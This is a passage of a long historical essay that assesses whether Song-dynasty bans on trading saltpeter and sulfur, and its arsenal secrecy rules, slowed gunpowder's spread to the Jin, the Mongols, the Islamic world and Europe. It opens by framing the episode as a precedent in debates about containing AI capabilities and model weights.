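# Gunpowder's spread from China as a precedent for failed technology containment

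## Gunpowder, the Song state and its rivals

Gunpowder is a mixture of saltpeter, sulfur and charcoal. Alchemists in China discovered it by the ninth century, and the armies of the Song dynasty (960–1279) used it in a range of weapons. The Song government banned its subjects from selling the ingredients across its northern border and kept its arsenal's procedures secret. The states north of the border acquired gunpowder weapons anyway, and by the fourteenth century the technology had reached western Europe.

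People sometimes cite the episode as a precedent in debates about artificial intelligence. They argue that a state tried and failed to keep a decisive weapon from its enemies, so attempts to keep AI capabilities or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) from rivals will fail too. Gunpowder certainly spread, but it is much harder to establish whether the Song controls slowed it down, and whether AI would spread in the same way is a separate question. The word "decisive" may also overstate gunpowder's role, because for much of the Song period it was used mainly as an incendiary.

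### The Song and its neighbors

The Song was rich and populous, but it was one of several states and often fared worse in land wars with the others.

| State | Dates | Rulers | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Song | 960–1127 | Chinese | Most of China, with the capital at Kaifeng on the northern plain |
| Southern Song | 1127–1279 | Chinese | The south only, with the capital at Hangzhou |
| Liao | 907–1125 | Khitan | Manchuria, Mongolia and a strip of north China around today's Beijing |
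| Western Xia | 1038–1227 | Tangut | The northwest, across the trade road to Central Asia |
| Jin | 1115–1234 | Jurchen | Manchuria at first, later all of north China |
| Mongol empire, and in China the Yuan dynasty | From 1206; Yuan 1271–1368 | Mongol | The steppe, then north China, and from 1279 the whole country |

In the eleventh century, when the Song banned trade in gunpowder ingredients, its enemies were the Liao and the Western Xia. The Song then allied with the Jin against the Liao. Once the Liao had collapsed, the Jin turned on the Song, took Kaifeng and drove the court south. A century later the Song allied with the Mongols against the Jin, and the Mongols likewise attacked the Song after the Jin fell.

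Tonio Andrade, a historian at Emory University whom Archaeology's *Fire Lances and Cannons* (2020) quotes at length, thinks the constant fighting probably sped up the improvement of gunpowder weapons. Historians had long taken the Song's record in these wars as proof of military weakness. If Andrade is right, the rivals were part of the reason the weapons developed as fast as they did, and not just recipients of a finished Chinese invention.

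### What the ingredients do

Charcoal is the main fuel in gunpowder. Sulfur also burns, and because it catches fire easily, it helps the mixture light and the flame spread. Saltpeter, or potassium nitrate, supplies oxygen, so gunpowder can burn inside a sealed shell or at the closed end of a tube, where an ordinary fire would go out for lack of air. A mixture with little saltpeter flares, but adding more can make it explode.

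Anyone with wood can make charcoal, but good saltpeter was harder to produce. In *The guns of Kaifêng-Fu*, the historian of Chinese science Joseph Needham (1979) called saltpeter the "limiting factor". According to an early Chinese alchemical text, a Central Asian monk traveling through north China in 664 remarked that one district was full of saltpeter and asked why nobody used it. He and his companions tested some and found it useless, but saltpeter from another deposit farther on behaved almost as well as that of Udyana, a country in what is now northern Pakistan. China therefore had no monopoly on the mineral, but the ability to tell good material from bad and to purify it was rare. Needham traced that skill in China from about 500 to 1200, before saltpeter became known in the Islamic world or Europe. In the later part of that period, artisans were producing large amounts of saltpeter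 of fairly constant quality, yet they could not explain to scholars exactly how.

The Song itself, though, was short of sulfur. Yamauchi (山内), in *日本史とアジア史の一接点*, a study of the medieval sulfur trade, points out that the volcanic regions of today's China lay in the lands of the Liao, the Jin, the Western Xia and Dali, a kingdom in the southwest. The Song therefore had to buy sulfur abroad. Early in 1084 the emperor ordered more than a million arrows, including gunpowder arrows, for an army fighting the Western Xia. Twenty-three days later he approved a plan to send merchants to Japan to buy about 300 tonnes of sulfur, in five lots. No known Chinese record shows whether they sailed. A Japanese court document of 1085 lists five newly arrived Song merchants, although such reports normally gave only one name, and Yamauchi concludes that the purchase probably went ahead. The match between five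 merchants and five lots is suggestive, but it is thin evidence for a cargo of that size.

Sulfur also came from Java and Korea, and a Persian writer of 1258 described a merchant who planned to ship it to China from the Persian Gulf because he had heard that the price was good. Far Outliers' *Ryukyu Exports to Ming China* (2025), an extract from Gregory Smits's history of the Ryukyu islands, reports that in the late fourteenth century, after the Song had fallen, China was rich in saltpeter but still lacked sulfur in a readily usable form. So outsiders trying to learn the technology were short of saltpeter, while the state trying to contain it depended on foreign sellers for sulfur.

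### From fire drug to gun

The early evidence for gunpowder is a warning in a Daoist text, which Macmillan's *Zooming In* dates to the mid-ninth century. The text tells alchemists not to combine the ingredients, because some who did had burned their hands and faces and even the house they were working in. The warning appears in a list of some thirty-five elixir recipes that the text describes as wrong or dangerous. The alchemists were looking for medicines that would prolong life, and the Chinese word for gunpowder, *huoyao*, still means "fire drug".

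According to Needham, soldiers were using gunpowder by 919, but only to ignite a flamethrower that burned petroleum. Incendiary weapons followed, typically the fire arrow, which carried a gunpowder charge and was at first used to set things alight. Its beginnings are hard to date because Chinese writers had used the same term since at least the fourth century for arrows carrying other burning material, and later used it for rockets too. Needham dated the first simple gunpowder bombs and grenades to about 1000. Stephen Haw (2013), in *The Mongol Empire*, argues from Chinese sources that a range of gunpowder weapons was already in use in the late tenth and early eleventh centuries, earlier than historians had thought.

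In 1044 Song officials finished the *Wujing Zongyao*, a military manual for the court that contains the oldest surviving formulas for gunpowder. Chiculture, a Hong Kong site on Chinese history, lists three of them: one for a fireball, one for a fireball with spikes and one for a ball of poisonous smoke. Needham compared such mixtures to rocket fuel, which goes off with a "whoosh" and does little damage by blast. The oldest surviving copy of the manual dates from 1510, and later editors added pictures of cannon, which appear nowhere in the text, so it has to be read with caution. Needham once bought a Ming-dynasty (1368–1644) copy in Beijing that lacked the whole gunpowder chapter. He took this as a sign that the information was still restricted centuries after the Song. He may be right, but the chapter could also have gone missing for another reason.

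Early bombs were frightening but not yet very destructive. When the Jin attacked Kaifeng in 1126, the Song commander Li Gang had "thunder bombs" thrown at them by night and wrote that the enemy howled with fright. Needham dated the really powerful explosions to around 1230, when richer mixtures could break city gates and bring down walls.

In 2017 archaeologists dug up seventeen iron bombs at Baidicheng, a fortress on the Yangtze that the Southern Song held against the Mongols until 1278. Sichuan University reports, in *The archaeometallurgy team published an article in Archaeological Research in Asia*, that one was still full and that its contents threw off sparks when the researchers held a lit match to them. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *The earliest loaded iron bomb excavated from the Baidicheng fort site, Chongqing*, describe the filling as the earliest remnant of black powder.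 The find shows that the Song had iron-cased bombs in the thirteenth century. It is hard to judge from the filling how strong they were, because it now contains very little potassium, and the saltpeter, which dissolves in water, may have washed out.

The fire lance was a spear with a gunpowder-filled tube that shot flame. Its first well-documented use in battle came in 1132, when Chen Gui defended the city of De'an, north of the middle Yangtze, though Needham dated the siege to about 1120. Each lance burned for about five minutes, so defenders could deter attackers from climbing a wall by passing fresh lances along it. Needham believed the weapon was nearly two centuries older, because a silk banner of about 950 from the Dunhuang caves shows a demon pointing a flaming tube at the Buddha. Later versions also shot out pellets, scrap iron or broken pottery, and the largest stood on frames or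 wheels.

A true gun is a barrel from which gunpowder drives a projectile that fills the bore. The fire lance lacked this tight fit, so loose scrap flew out among the flames and much of the force escaped around it. Historians' dates for the first true guns differ by most of a century. In *The Invention of the First Gun*, Sinvany (2015) divides historians into those who favor a date around 1280 and those who favor one before 1200. Needham, who settled on about 1290, belongs to the first group. Haw thinks true firearms had "quite probably" appeared by 1200.

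The evidence from surviving weapons is inconclusive. A bronze hand cannon from Xanadu, the Mongol summer capital, bears a date equivalent to 1298, but Andrade warns that even this one may have worked more like a fire lance than a gun in the modern sense. Two metal cannons from Gansu, in former Western Xia territory, may be several decades older. One still had an iron ball and some gunpowder in its barrel. If the cannons are that old, this powder and the filling of the Baidicheng bomb are both candidates for the oldest surviving gunpowder. But neither cannon has an inscription, and their proposed date is based on where they were unearthed.

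If the gun dates from the 1280s, it appeared after the Southern Song had fallen, so no Song policy could have contained it. If it is older than 1200, the Song may have had guns to hide. In that case, if the proposed date of the Gansu cannons is right, a hostile neighbor also had guns within about a generation, and may have had them first.

The word "gunpowder" could thus refer to very different weapons at different dates. Officials enforcing the eleventh-century bans were guarding the ingredients of fire arrows and smoke balls. The cannon that European artists drew in the 1320s probably did not exist when those bans began. Saying that gunpowder escaped Song control therefore means little without specifying a date and a weapon. Needham also doubted that any of these weapons transformed China, since they supplemented older arms and the imperial bureaucracy carried on much as before. The word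 "decisive" fits the artillery that knocked down French castles in the fifteenth century much better than anything the Song was trying to keep from the Liao.

### Containment, its aims and the carriers

Containment means any attempt by those who hold a technology to keep others from getting it. People often judge its success by different aims.

Prevention, the most ambitious aim, means that nobody else ever gets the technology. The Song would have failed at it if a single foreign workshop had produced usable fire arrows. Delay means only that others get the technology later than they otherwise would. A border ban that set the Liao back twenty years would have achieved delay, even if every Liao garrison eventually had fire arrows. Denial means keeping the technology from one specific rival. The Song would have achieved it by keeping saltpeter from the Western Xia throughout a particular war,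 regardless of what merchants were selling in Java at the time.

Each aim also has to be judged on different evidence. A single reliably dated foreign weapon is enough to show that prevention failed. To judge denial, a historian has to know what a particular enemy had in its arsenal in a given year. Delay is the hardest to judge, because the historian has to estimate what would have happened without the ban.

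A technology can spread in several ways, and a control that stops one may leave the others open. The most familiar is through written knowledge. Anyone who got hold of the 1044 manual, for example, could copy its formulas. Another is through materials, such as a shipload of Japanese sulfur. Skilled people also carry knowledge that nobody has written down, including what the saltpeter makers could not put into words. The Song had itself gained in this way in 975, when the southern state of Wuyue sent it a unit of soldiers trained to use fire arrows.

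Finished weapons can also spread a technology, because an army can use a captured bomb at once and its craftsmen can take it apart. The defenders of Baidicheng may have had this in mind. Sixteen of the seventeen bombs lay with other weapons at the bottom of an old water pool, under stones and mud. Sichuan University's account suggests that someone filled in the pool after the surrender to keep the weapons from the Yuan army. By then, the Mongols had already been fighting with gunpowder weapons for decades.

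One carrier is often not enough to spread a technology. Japan shipped sulfur to China for centuries, and its merchants knew how fiercely sulfur burned. In 1309 a group of them, furious at extortion by local officials, used it to set fire to the port city of Ningbo. Japan had no saltpeter of its own but could presumably have bought some from the mainland. Yet Yamauchi knows of no record of anyone importing saltpeter to Japan for gunpowder before the sixteenth century, and leaves the reason open.

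## What the Song restricted and how its rivals got gunpowder

The evidence for the Song trade bans and the arsenal's secrecy rule comes from the 1060s and 1070s. By then the court had been rewarding inventors of gunpowder weapons for about a century and had printed some of their designs.

### The trade bans

Modern accounts usually mention three measures and disagree about what each one forbade.

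| Year usually given | What modern accounts describe | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1067 | A ban on selling saltpeter and sulfur to foreigners | Hebei and Hedong, two provinces on the northern border |
| 1073 | A ban on all subjects' trading saltpeter and sulfur with the Liao | The Liao border |
| 1076 | A ban on private dealing in both, sometimes called a state monopoly | The same two provinces or the whole country, depending on the account |

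The best check on the supposed ban of 1067 is the official history of the Song, compiled under the Yuan and finished around 1345. According to its chapter on trade, the court set penalties for private trade with foreigners in 1076 because so many people were trading outside the official markets in Hebei. Soon afterwards it banned private dealing in saltpeter and sulfur there and in Hedong. Sinvany quotes a translation by Peter Lorge, a historian of Chinese warfare, which describes the banned trade as "private markets in sulfur, saltpeter and lugan shi". The same passage of the history dates a change in how officials ran the Hebei markets to 1067, so the supposed ban of that year may be the later measure with the wrong date.

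The decree of 1073 applied to more people than the provincial ban, because it bound all the emperor's subjects, but it concerned only the Liao border. Hedong also bordered the Western Xia, so officials may have aimed the provincial ban at both neighbors. They could not have aimed either ban at the Jin, the rival that took Kaifeng, because the Jurchen leader Aguda founded that state only in 1115. The Southern Song did later restrict trade with the Jin, and smuggling followed, but the bans that people cite as failed containment are the eleventh-century ones.

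It is also unclear how much the bans were about weapons. Lugan shi is calamine, a zinc ore with no role in gunpowder, so officials may have been thinking about valuable minerals in general. A sulfur ban is very unlikely to have deprived the Liao of much sulfur, since the Song was the side that ran short. Officials may have cared as much about conserving their own supply as about denying it to the enemy. The Song is more likely to have been trying to deny its rivals saltpeter, because according to Sinvany the main producing districts were in Song territory.

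The phrase "state monopoly" also needs some qualification. According to Sinvany, private producers extracted saltpeter locally, and the government collected it as tax or tribute, in raw or nearly raw form. State workshops then turned it into weapons. The monopoly was therefore tightest over weapons production, and many private producers had handled the saltpeter before that stage.

Lorge estimated how much saltpeter the Song would have needed under the formulas in the 1044 manual if all 500,000 jin of sulfur in the 1084 plan to buy from Japan had gone into gunpowder. Sinvany reports the results in liang, but the arithmetic only works in jin, a unit sixteen times as large. That puts the estimate between 925,000 and 1.43 million jin, or roughly 550 to 860 tonnes. Officials would have had to gather all this from local producers, any of whom could have secretly sold some to other buyers.

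Enforcement seems to have been weak. Sinvany cites a Chinese study of the northwestern frontier which concludes that officials could rarely enforce such prohibitions and black markets flourished. Samurai Archives, a reference site on Japanese history, reports that the Song also banned the export of iron, books and bronze coin, but all of these left the country anyway, some of them traded to Japan for goods that included sulfur. The site is a weak source for Song policy, but if it is right, illegal exports helped to pay for an ingredient of Song gunpowder.

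### Secrecy and publicity

Song Minqiu, a scholar who died in 1079, recorded the secrecy rule in a description of Kaifeng. Needham published an English translation in his history of Chinese military technology, and his papers include a typed copy, the Needham Research Institute's *Typed translation of an 11th century text by Sung Min-Chhiu*. Song Minqiu listed ten departments under the Arsenals Administration, including one that made gunpowder and another that handled petroleum for flamethrowers. Others worked leather, twisted hemp rope and fired bricks. Each department had fixed specifications and procedures, which those in charge learned by heart, and it was "absolutely forbidden to divulge the text to outsiders".

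The rule applied equally to rope, bricks and gunpowder. It looks like ordinary arsenal discipline, and there is no sign that anyone designed it specifically for gunpowder. It also protected only a text, so people who had memorized the procedures took that knowledge with them when they moved or were taken elsewhere.

For much of the preceding century the court had deliberately spread this knowledge. In 970 it rewarded Feng Jisheng, whom the head of a weapons bureau had sent to demonstrate a new fire arrow. In 1000 a soldier named Tang Fu earned a reward for gunpowder arrows, gunpowder caltrops and pots that spewed fire. Two years later a local militiaman, Shi Pu, showed his own fireballs and arrows to officials, who were so impressed that the court had a team print plans and instructions for distribution throughout the realm. According to the official history, the rewards prompted a great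 many people to present new techniques.

The court had good reason to do this, because a weapon design kept in Kaifeng was of no use to a garrison commander several weeks' march away, and the next improvement might come from a militiaman. But printed instructions are much easier for rivals to get than a secret held by a few craftsmen. If Haw is right in *The Mongol Empire* that the Song already had a range of gunpowder weapons in the late tenth century, its neighbors had two or three generations to learn of them before the first ban.

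The court kept distributing gunpowder weapons to its garrisons after the bans. In 1083 it sent 100,000 gunpowder arrows to one garrison and 250,000 to another, probably for the war it was then fighting against the Western Xia. Sinvany thinks it reasonable to assume that Xia troops picked up weapons that Song soldiers dropped or abandoned, in this war or in the earlier one that began around 1040. No record confirms this, but the Song suffered several routs, and it would be odd if Xia troops had never found an unburned arrow.

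The Western Xia could probably have read a recipe as well. It had bureaus that translated Chinese books, including military texts, into Tangut, and the Liao used Chinese at court. Sinvany also points to a Xia legal text whose rules for managing the state's medical stores mention sulfur and several kinds of saltpeter. So the Xia had at least small amounts of both, and somebody there could tell the kinds of saltpeter apart. Even so, Sinvany found little evidence that gunpowder weapons had spread beyond the Song before 1127. Written knowledge, samples and a little material may all have crossed the border without producing a foreign weapons industry.

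### The sieges of Kaifeng

The Jin army that reached Kaifeng early in 1126 expected an easy campaign. The defenders used fire arrows, incendiary bombs and the thunderclap bomb against it. The thunderclap bomb, a bamboo tube inside a ball of gunpowder and broken porcelain, had been described in the 1044 manual, but this was its first recorded use in battle. The Jin withdrew after the Song paid a ransom in silk and treasure.

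The Jin came back several months later with gunpowder bombs that captured Song artisans had made for them. The two sides bombarded each other with similar weapons. A Jin account describes fire bombs falling "like rain" at one of the city gates. The Song added a new bomb filled with molten metal, but the city fell early in 1127, and the Jin took another 20,000 fire arrows from it.

The captured craftsmen mattered most because they gave the Jin the ability to make bombs, whereas the captured arrows would run out. Neither of the Song controls could have stopped the Jin from gaining that ability this way, since the trade bans applied to merchants and the arsenal rule to documents. No surviving evidence suggests that the Jin needed a copy of the manual or smuggled saltpeter.

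It is harder to tell whether the Jin also needed Song territory. The artisans must have had ingredients in 1126, perhaps from captured stores or from the northern districts that Jin armies were overrunning. After 1127 the Jin certainly held much of the land that had supplied the Song. Sinvany mapped the places that yielded iron and saltpeter, once with the borders of 1080 and once with those of 1200. On the 1080 map, nearly all of them lie inside the Song. On the 1200 map, the Jin hold major iron deposits and saltpeter districts in the north, and the Southern Song keeps others in the south.

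Sinvany therefore treats 1127 as the year when a Song monopoly on the materials ended. The maps are rougher than that conclusion suggests. The iron data come from Song tax receipts of about 1078, but the saltpeter districts come from both Song records and records from the Ming, which began almost three centuries later. Only one marked saltpeter site is a specific place of production. Saltpeter in the Jin and Xia states has also hardly been studied, so a blank area on the map may be a gap in the records. The broad claim still seems right, because the Jin conquered Hebei and Hedong, which the ban had covered, and saltpeter from those regions no longer had to cross a border to reach an enemy of the Song.

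### From the Jin to the Mongols

The Jin were still less skilled than the Song in some uses of gunpowder eighty years after Kaifeng. In 1129 the Song ordered all its warships to carry trebuchets for throwing gunpowder bombs, and for some time it was the stronger side on the water. A Song fleet caught Jin ships at anchor off Shandong in 1159 and burned several hundred of them with gunpowder arrows. In 1161 another Song force broke up a Jin transport fleet on the Yangtze with thunderclap bombs. When the Jin besieged Xiangyang in 1206–07, both armies had gunpowder, but the Jin used it only in arrows, to burn moored boats. The defenders also used several kinds of bomb, and drove the besiegers off.

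Fifteen years later the Jin had better bombs than the Song. At Qizhou, near the Yangtze, in 1221 they threw bombs with iron cases, which burst with far more force than the Song's softer-cased ones. Zhao Yurong, a Song commander who survived the siege, left an account of the wounds they caused among the defenders. A traditional story, which may well be made up, traces the invention to a fox hunter called Iron Li, who around 1189 filled a pottery bottle with gunpowder and used the bang to scare foxes into his nets. Andrade takes the bombs at Qizhou as the first good evidence of truly explosive gunpowder, though Haw puts it at least sixty years earlier, in the fighting on the Yangtze in 1161.

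The Song then adopted the iron bomb. An inventory from the arsenal at Jiankang, today's Nanjing, records about 35,000 iron bomb shells made between 1259 and 1261. (Sinvany noticed that a modern historian had miscopied the figure as 3,500.) The fire lance passed from the Song to the Jin. The Song used it against the Jin at De'an, and a century later the Jin used it against the Mongols at Kaifeng. For more than a hundred years, the technology moved back and forth between two states that were both improving it, so a policy of keeping it inside the Song no longer had much meaning.

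The Mongols got gunpowder mainly by taking over the people who had it. They invaded the Jin in 1211, and many Jin officers, including Chinese and Khitans, defected to them with their troops. By the time the Mongols besieged Kaifeng in 1232, they had Chinese engineers and siege crews. The defenders had iron bombs and fire lances, which according to the official Jin history were the only two weapons the Mongols feared. The Jin state fell in 1234, and the Mongols took over its craftsmen and arsenals. By the end of the decade, they were throwing gunpowder bombs at Song cities.

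The career of Li Ting, a Mongol commander of Jurchen descent, shows how completely gunpowder had passed to the Song's rivals. In 1287 the Yuan court sent him to Manchuria to suppress a revolt by the Mongol prince Nayan. Li Ting led ten men into the enemy camp at night and set off *huopao*, a word that could mean several kinds of gunpowder weapon, and the rebels panicked and began killing one another. The following year his soldiers carried similar weapons across a river on their backs. Needham concluded that weapons carried this way must have been handguns. If he was right, a general descended from the Jurchens, who had taken gunpowder from the Song, was using guns for the Mongols against other Mongols within a decade of the Song's fall.

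It is hard to say which captured arsenal or group of defectors first gave the Mongols gunpowder. They conquered the Western Xia in 1227 and spent much of the following half century fighting the Song. Each conquest brought them more weapons and more people who knew how to make them, so there was no single leak that better border controls could have prevented.

### Did the bans fail?

If the bans were meant to prevent the Song's rivals from getting gunpowder, they failed. The Jin had gunpowder bombs within a year of going to war with the Song. A defender of the bans could argue that they delayed the spread of gunpowder, since 59 years passed between the ban of 1067 and the Jin bombs of 1126. The gap is 53 years if counted from the decree of 1073, and 50 if counted from 1076.

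None of these numbers measures how long the ban delayed the Song's rivals. The count starts with a ban aimed mainly at the Liao and ends with a success by the Jin, who had no state for most of the period. It also leaves out what would have happened without a ban. The Liao may have had no interest in fire arrows, in which case they would have gone without them for 59 years whatever the Song did. But if they wanted them, they might have had them by 1080, and the ban would have failed decades before the count ends.

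Evidence about the Liao might settle this, but there is very little. Andrade takes the 1073 decree as a sign that the Liao knew about gunpowder and wanted the ingredients. Sinvany concludes from the Song prohibitions that a black market existed, and that the Liao and the Western Xia had too little saltpeter of their own to compete. Both conclusions are plausible, but the more saltpeter the neighbors got through the black market, the less a shortage can explain why they made no weapons.

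The lack of reports of Liao gunpowder is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Song and the Liao made peace in 1004 and largely kept it until the 1120s, so Song writers had hardly any chance to see Liao fire arrows in battle while the bans were in force. Few Liao records survive. The Western Xia is a better test, because it fought a major war with the Song in the 1080s. Song writers had every reason to mention gunpowder weapons used against them, but there is very little evidence that the Western Xia used any. This fits the view that the bans worked, at least for a time and against this enemy.

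It fits other explanations equally well. The Xia fought the Song to a stalemate in the 1080s without any known gunpowder weapons, and had beaten the Song badly forty years earlier, so its rulers may have seen little reason to copy them. Incendiaries are also more useful to an army attacking or defending walls than to cavalry in open country. A lack of trained workers could also have held the Xia back, however much saltpeter its merchants bought. The Jin had their own bombs within months of capturing Song artisans, which lends some support to this last explanation.

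The bans may have slowed the Western Xia somewhat, but the evidence is too thin to estimate by how much. Nobody can say with confidence whether they slowed the Liao. The bans did not slow the Jin, who got around them.

The Song controls could last only as long as the army could protect the saltpeter districts, the workshops and the people who worked in them. A trade ban can at most keep goods on one side of a border, and the Jin moved the border when they took Kaifeng in 1126–27. The city's loss is not evidence that the bans had already leaked. Smuggling probably happened, given how porous the frontier was, but showing that the bans leaked would require a Liao or Xia gunpowder weapon from before 1125, preferably with a reason to think that its saltpeter came from the Song.

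## How gunpowder reached the Islamic world, India and Europe

By the late 1230s the Mongols were throwing gunpowder bombs at Chinese cities. About thirty years later an English friar described gunpowder in Latin. By then the Mongols had conquered most of the land from north China to Iraq and Russia. Most historians suspect these conquests were connected to gunpowder's spread, but they disagree about how. Müller (2024) writes in the introduction to a book on fifteenth-century gunpowder technology that "we know surprisingly little" about how the technology crossed Eurasia.

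### The first evidence outside China

| Place | Earliest good evidence of gunpowder | Earliest good evidence of guns |
|---|---|---|
| China | Mid-ninth century; written formulas in 1044 | Disputed: from before 1200 to about 1290 |
| Latin Europe | About 1267 | 1326 |
| Middle East | About 1280, with saltpeter known by about 1240 | 1360s |
| India | Thirteenth century | Between about 1450 and 1475 |
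| Russia | Unclear | 1382 |

The oldest surviving mention of saltpeter in Arabic is in a book of medicines that the botanist Ibn al-Baytar finished about 1240. Arabic writers called saltpeter "Chinese snow". Needham thought they had learned of it a few decades earlier, because a slightly later history of medicine refers to a lost work on saltpeter.

Knowing saltpeter as a drug did not amount to knowing how to make gunpowder. The friar Roger Bacon was the first European to mention the mixture, in two treatises that Quillette's *Europe's Big Bang* (2021) dates to about 1267. As an example, he described a firecracker, a thumb-sized toy made in many parts of the world that went off louder than thunder. Around 1280 Hasan al-Rammah wrote the first Arabic account of gunpowder in war. The *Liber Ignium* dates from about the same time. It is a Latin collection of incendiary recipes attributed to Marcus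 Graecus, who may never have existed.

The first secure evidence of guns outside China comes from Latin Europe. In 1321 a well-traveled Venetian listed the equipment needed for a new crusade and left out gunpowder weapons, so Europeans probably did not have guns yet. They had them by the end of 1326. According to the University of Oxford's *Firearms*, a book on kingship that Walter de Milemete prepared for Edward III at that time contains the earliest European picture of a gun. Needham described these first European guns as vase-shaped, with a rounded belly and a flared mouth. They must have been very inaccurate, but accuracy mattered less against a castle wall.

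The two surviving texts, the formulas of 1044 and Bacon's, are 223 years apart. If Haw is right that the Song had gunpowder weapons in the late tenth century, the interval grows by several decades, and if the count starts with the alchemists' warning, it grows to about four centuries. Gunpowder may also have reached Europe before Bacon wrote, which would shorten the interval. The Song bans can explain at most part of the 223 years, because the Jin had gunpowder bombs from 1126. For the last 141 years, the Song was no longer the only state that could have passed the technology on.

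The gun seems to have traveled much faster. It reached Europe 36 years after Needham's date of about 1290, 28 years after the Xanadu gun of 1298, and 46 years after the date of 1280 that some historians prefer. The interval was therefore fifty years or less if the gun appeared after the Southern Song fell. It was 126 years if Haw's date of 1200 is right, and roughly a hundred if the two undated cannons from Gansu really belong to the early thirteenth century. If the short interval is right, part of the reason may be that Europeans in the 1320s already had gunpowder, whereas in Bacon's day they were only just learning about saltpeter.

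### The case for the Mongol armies

Haw and Iqtidar Alam Khan, a historian of medieval India, think that Mongol armies carried gunpowder west. Their best evidence is the campaign of Hülegü, who left Mongolia in 1253 after his brother, the great khan Möngke, sent him to conquer Iran and Iraq. The Persian historian Juvayni, who served on Hülegü's staff, wrote that Möngke had sent to China for a thousand households of catapult operators, along with men who threw *naft*.

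Much of the dispute is about what that word meant. *Naft* originally meant naphtha, a flammable petroleum liquid that Middle Eastern armies had used for centuries. In the second half of the thirteenth century, writers began to use the word for gunpowder as well. Khan takes it to mean gunpowder in the accounts of Hülegü's army. There is a good practical argument for this reading. The Chinese armies of the 1250s relied on gunpowder to set things alight, and it would have been odd to bring naphtha crews from China to a region where petroleum seeped out of the ground and local soldiers already knew how to throw it.

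Juvayni described an "ox bow" used in the 1256 siege of Maymun-Diz, a mountain fortress in northern Iran that belonged to the Nizari Ismailis, whom Europeans called the Assassins. He wrote that Chinese craftsmen had built it, that it had a range of 2,500 paces, and that its "meteoric shafts" burned many of the defenders. Oğuz (2023), in *An Enquiry into Gunpowder Weapons Used by Hülegü in the Middle East*, compares this passage with the Song military manual of 1044, which describes a giant crossbow with three bows, also called the "eight-ox crossbow", whose arrows could carry gunpowder. Another Persian author, Shirazi, described a machine with three bows in Hülegü's army that shot arrows about a meter long. Their shafts were wrapped in horse or ox hide, which Oğuz thinks was meant to protect the wood from fire.

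The machines match too closely to be a coincidence, so a Chinese siege crossbow was almost certainly at Maymun-Diz, and Chinese crews knew how to put gunpowder on its arrows. Oğuz also argues that the arrows carried explosive bombs and had rockets to extend their range, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

The argument for bombs relies on Mustawfi, a historian who died in the 1340s and cannot have seen the siege. Mustawfi wrote that the arrowheads held more than 600 *deram*, or about 1.2 kilograms, of "blue poison". Oğuz takes this to be gunpowder, partly because a *deram* equaled the weight of 48 grains of barley, which would suit a substance made of particles. But the definition of a unit of weight isn't evidence of what was weighed with it. Oğuz also thinks the amount agrees with the three or four jin of powder in the Song manual's thunderclap bomb. At about 0.6 kilograms to the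 jin, that is 1.8 to 2.4 kilograms, so the agreement is loose at best.

The argument for rockets starts from the range. The historian John Masson Smith pointed out that even if Juvayni's paces were really feet, the machine shot about 800 meters, roughly twice as far as Smith thought such a crossbow could. A rocket on the arrow might have added the extra distance. Haw has a similar theory, in which a fuse lit the rocket in midair so that it did not burn the crew. Oğuz agrees with both, but also accepts that Chinese crossbows in the eleventh century reached about 1,500 meters, in which case a shot of 800 meters needed no rocket. Smith also allowed that Juvayni may have exaggerated.

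### Doubts about the Mongol armies

The main sceptic Oğuz sets out to answer is Timothy May, a historian of the Mongol empire. May thinks that the "meteoric shafts" are one of Juvayni's many literary flourishes, and that if the arrows did burn anyone, ordinary naphtha could have done it. Nobody who wrote about the western campaigns mentioned an explosion, not even writers who hated the Mongols and would have had no reason to leave it out. The Mongols' enemies in China and Japan did write about Mongol bombs.

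May also doubts that the weapons were worth the trouble. The Mongols moved most of their equipment by camel, and ceramic bombs break and iron ones are heavy. A Chinese engineer who wanted to make powder on the spot would have needed to find saltpeter in a country where hardly anyone knew what it was for. The Mongols also had alternatives, since they controlled pastures near petroleum deposits and had counterweight trebuchets that could wreck a city's walls in days.

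Kate Raphael, who studied Mongol sieges along the Euphrates, found no firm evidence of gunpowder either. She and Oğuz disagree about another entry in the lists of Hülegü's specialists, the "*charkh* throwers". Raphael takes these men for trebuchet crews because *charkh* can mean a round object, while Oğuz takes them for crossbowmen because the word also meant a type of mechanical crossbow. Oğuz's reading seems more convincing, but neither translation shows that the men used gunpowder.

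The lack of any reported explosions is strong evidence against bombs at Maymun-Diz, but much weaker evidence against gunpowder arrows, because a Persian observer could easily have mistaken a weak, flaring charge for some kind of naphtha. Gunpowder arrows are therefore plausible, and perhaps more likely than not.

Even so, seeing a weapon used does not teach people how to make it. The link to al-Rammah is suggestive but incomplete. He called his rockets "Chinese arrows", so he or somebody he learned from associated them with China. In 1281 the Mamluks, who ruled Egypt and Syria, captured several of the Mongols' three-bowed machines after a battle at Homs and took them to Damascus. Al-Rammah was writing his book around this time. If any arrows captured with the machines still had powder on them, Mamluk craftsmen could have examined it, but no source describes them doing so.

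Hülegü's campaign is also a weaker explanation for how gunpowder reached Europe. Bacon wrote only eleven years after Maymun-Diz, and Hülegü's army never came near him. Other Mongol forces had invaded Poland and Hungary in 1241, and Haw thinks reports of poisonous weapons and gas at the battle of Liegnitz may refer to gunpowder, but the Polish chronicler who described the gas wrote about two centuries later. Needham thought the armies of 1241 had no use for the gunpowder weapons of the day, which did not suit mounted archers.

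### Travelers

Needham preferred to look among peaceful travelers across the Mongol empire. From the 1240s Franciscan friars traveled to the Mongol court, mostly as envoys seeking an ally against the Muslims. Rabban Bar Sauma, a Christian priest born in Beijing, reached Rome in 1287 and went on to Bordeaux, where he celebrated mass before the king of England. Italian merchants settled in Hangzhou, and a French artisan, Guillaume Boucher, worked for the great khan in Mongolia. Needham imagined that a Chinese gunner might have come west with one of these parties to seek his fortune, but admitted that no record of such a man was known.

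Bacon's date rules out several of these people as the original source of Europe's knowledge of gunpowder. Bar Sauma arrived twenty years too late to have told Bacon about it, and Marco Polo also came too late. They or their companions could still have brought news of the gun, which Needham thought most likely to have traveled between 1260 and 1300.

Friars visited the Mongols early enough to have brought knowledge of gunpowder back to Europe. William of Rubruck went to Mongolia in about 1253 and later knew Bacon, who belonged to the same order. May considers it a real possibility that Bacon learned of gunpowder from him, but William's long account of the journey never mentions it. John of Plano Carpini, who had gone a few years earlier, partly as a spy, did not mention it either, though he came home with detailed advice on how to fight the Mongols. He would surely have included an exploding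 weapon if he had known of one.

If people were making Bacon's toy firecracker in many countries by 1267, gunpowder may have spread as an amusement before any soldier in the west took an interest in it. A merchant could have brought a firecracker home without thinking it worth writing about. But like the idea of an unknown gunner, this idea predicts no evidence, so a lack of evidence can't count against it.

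### Did anyone else invent the gun?

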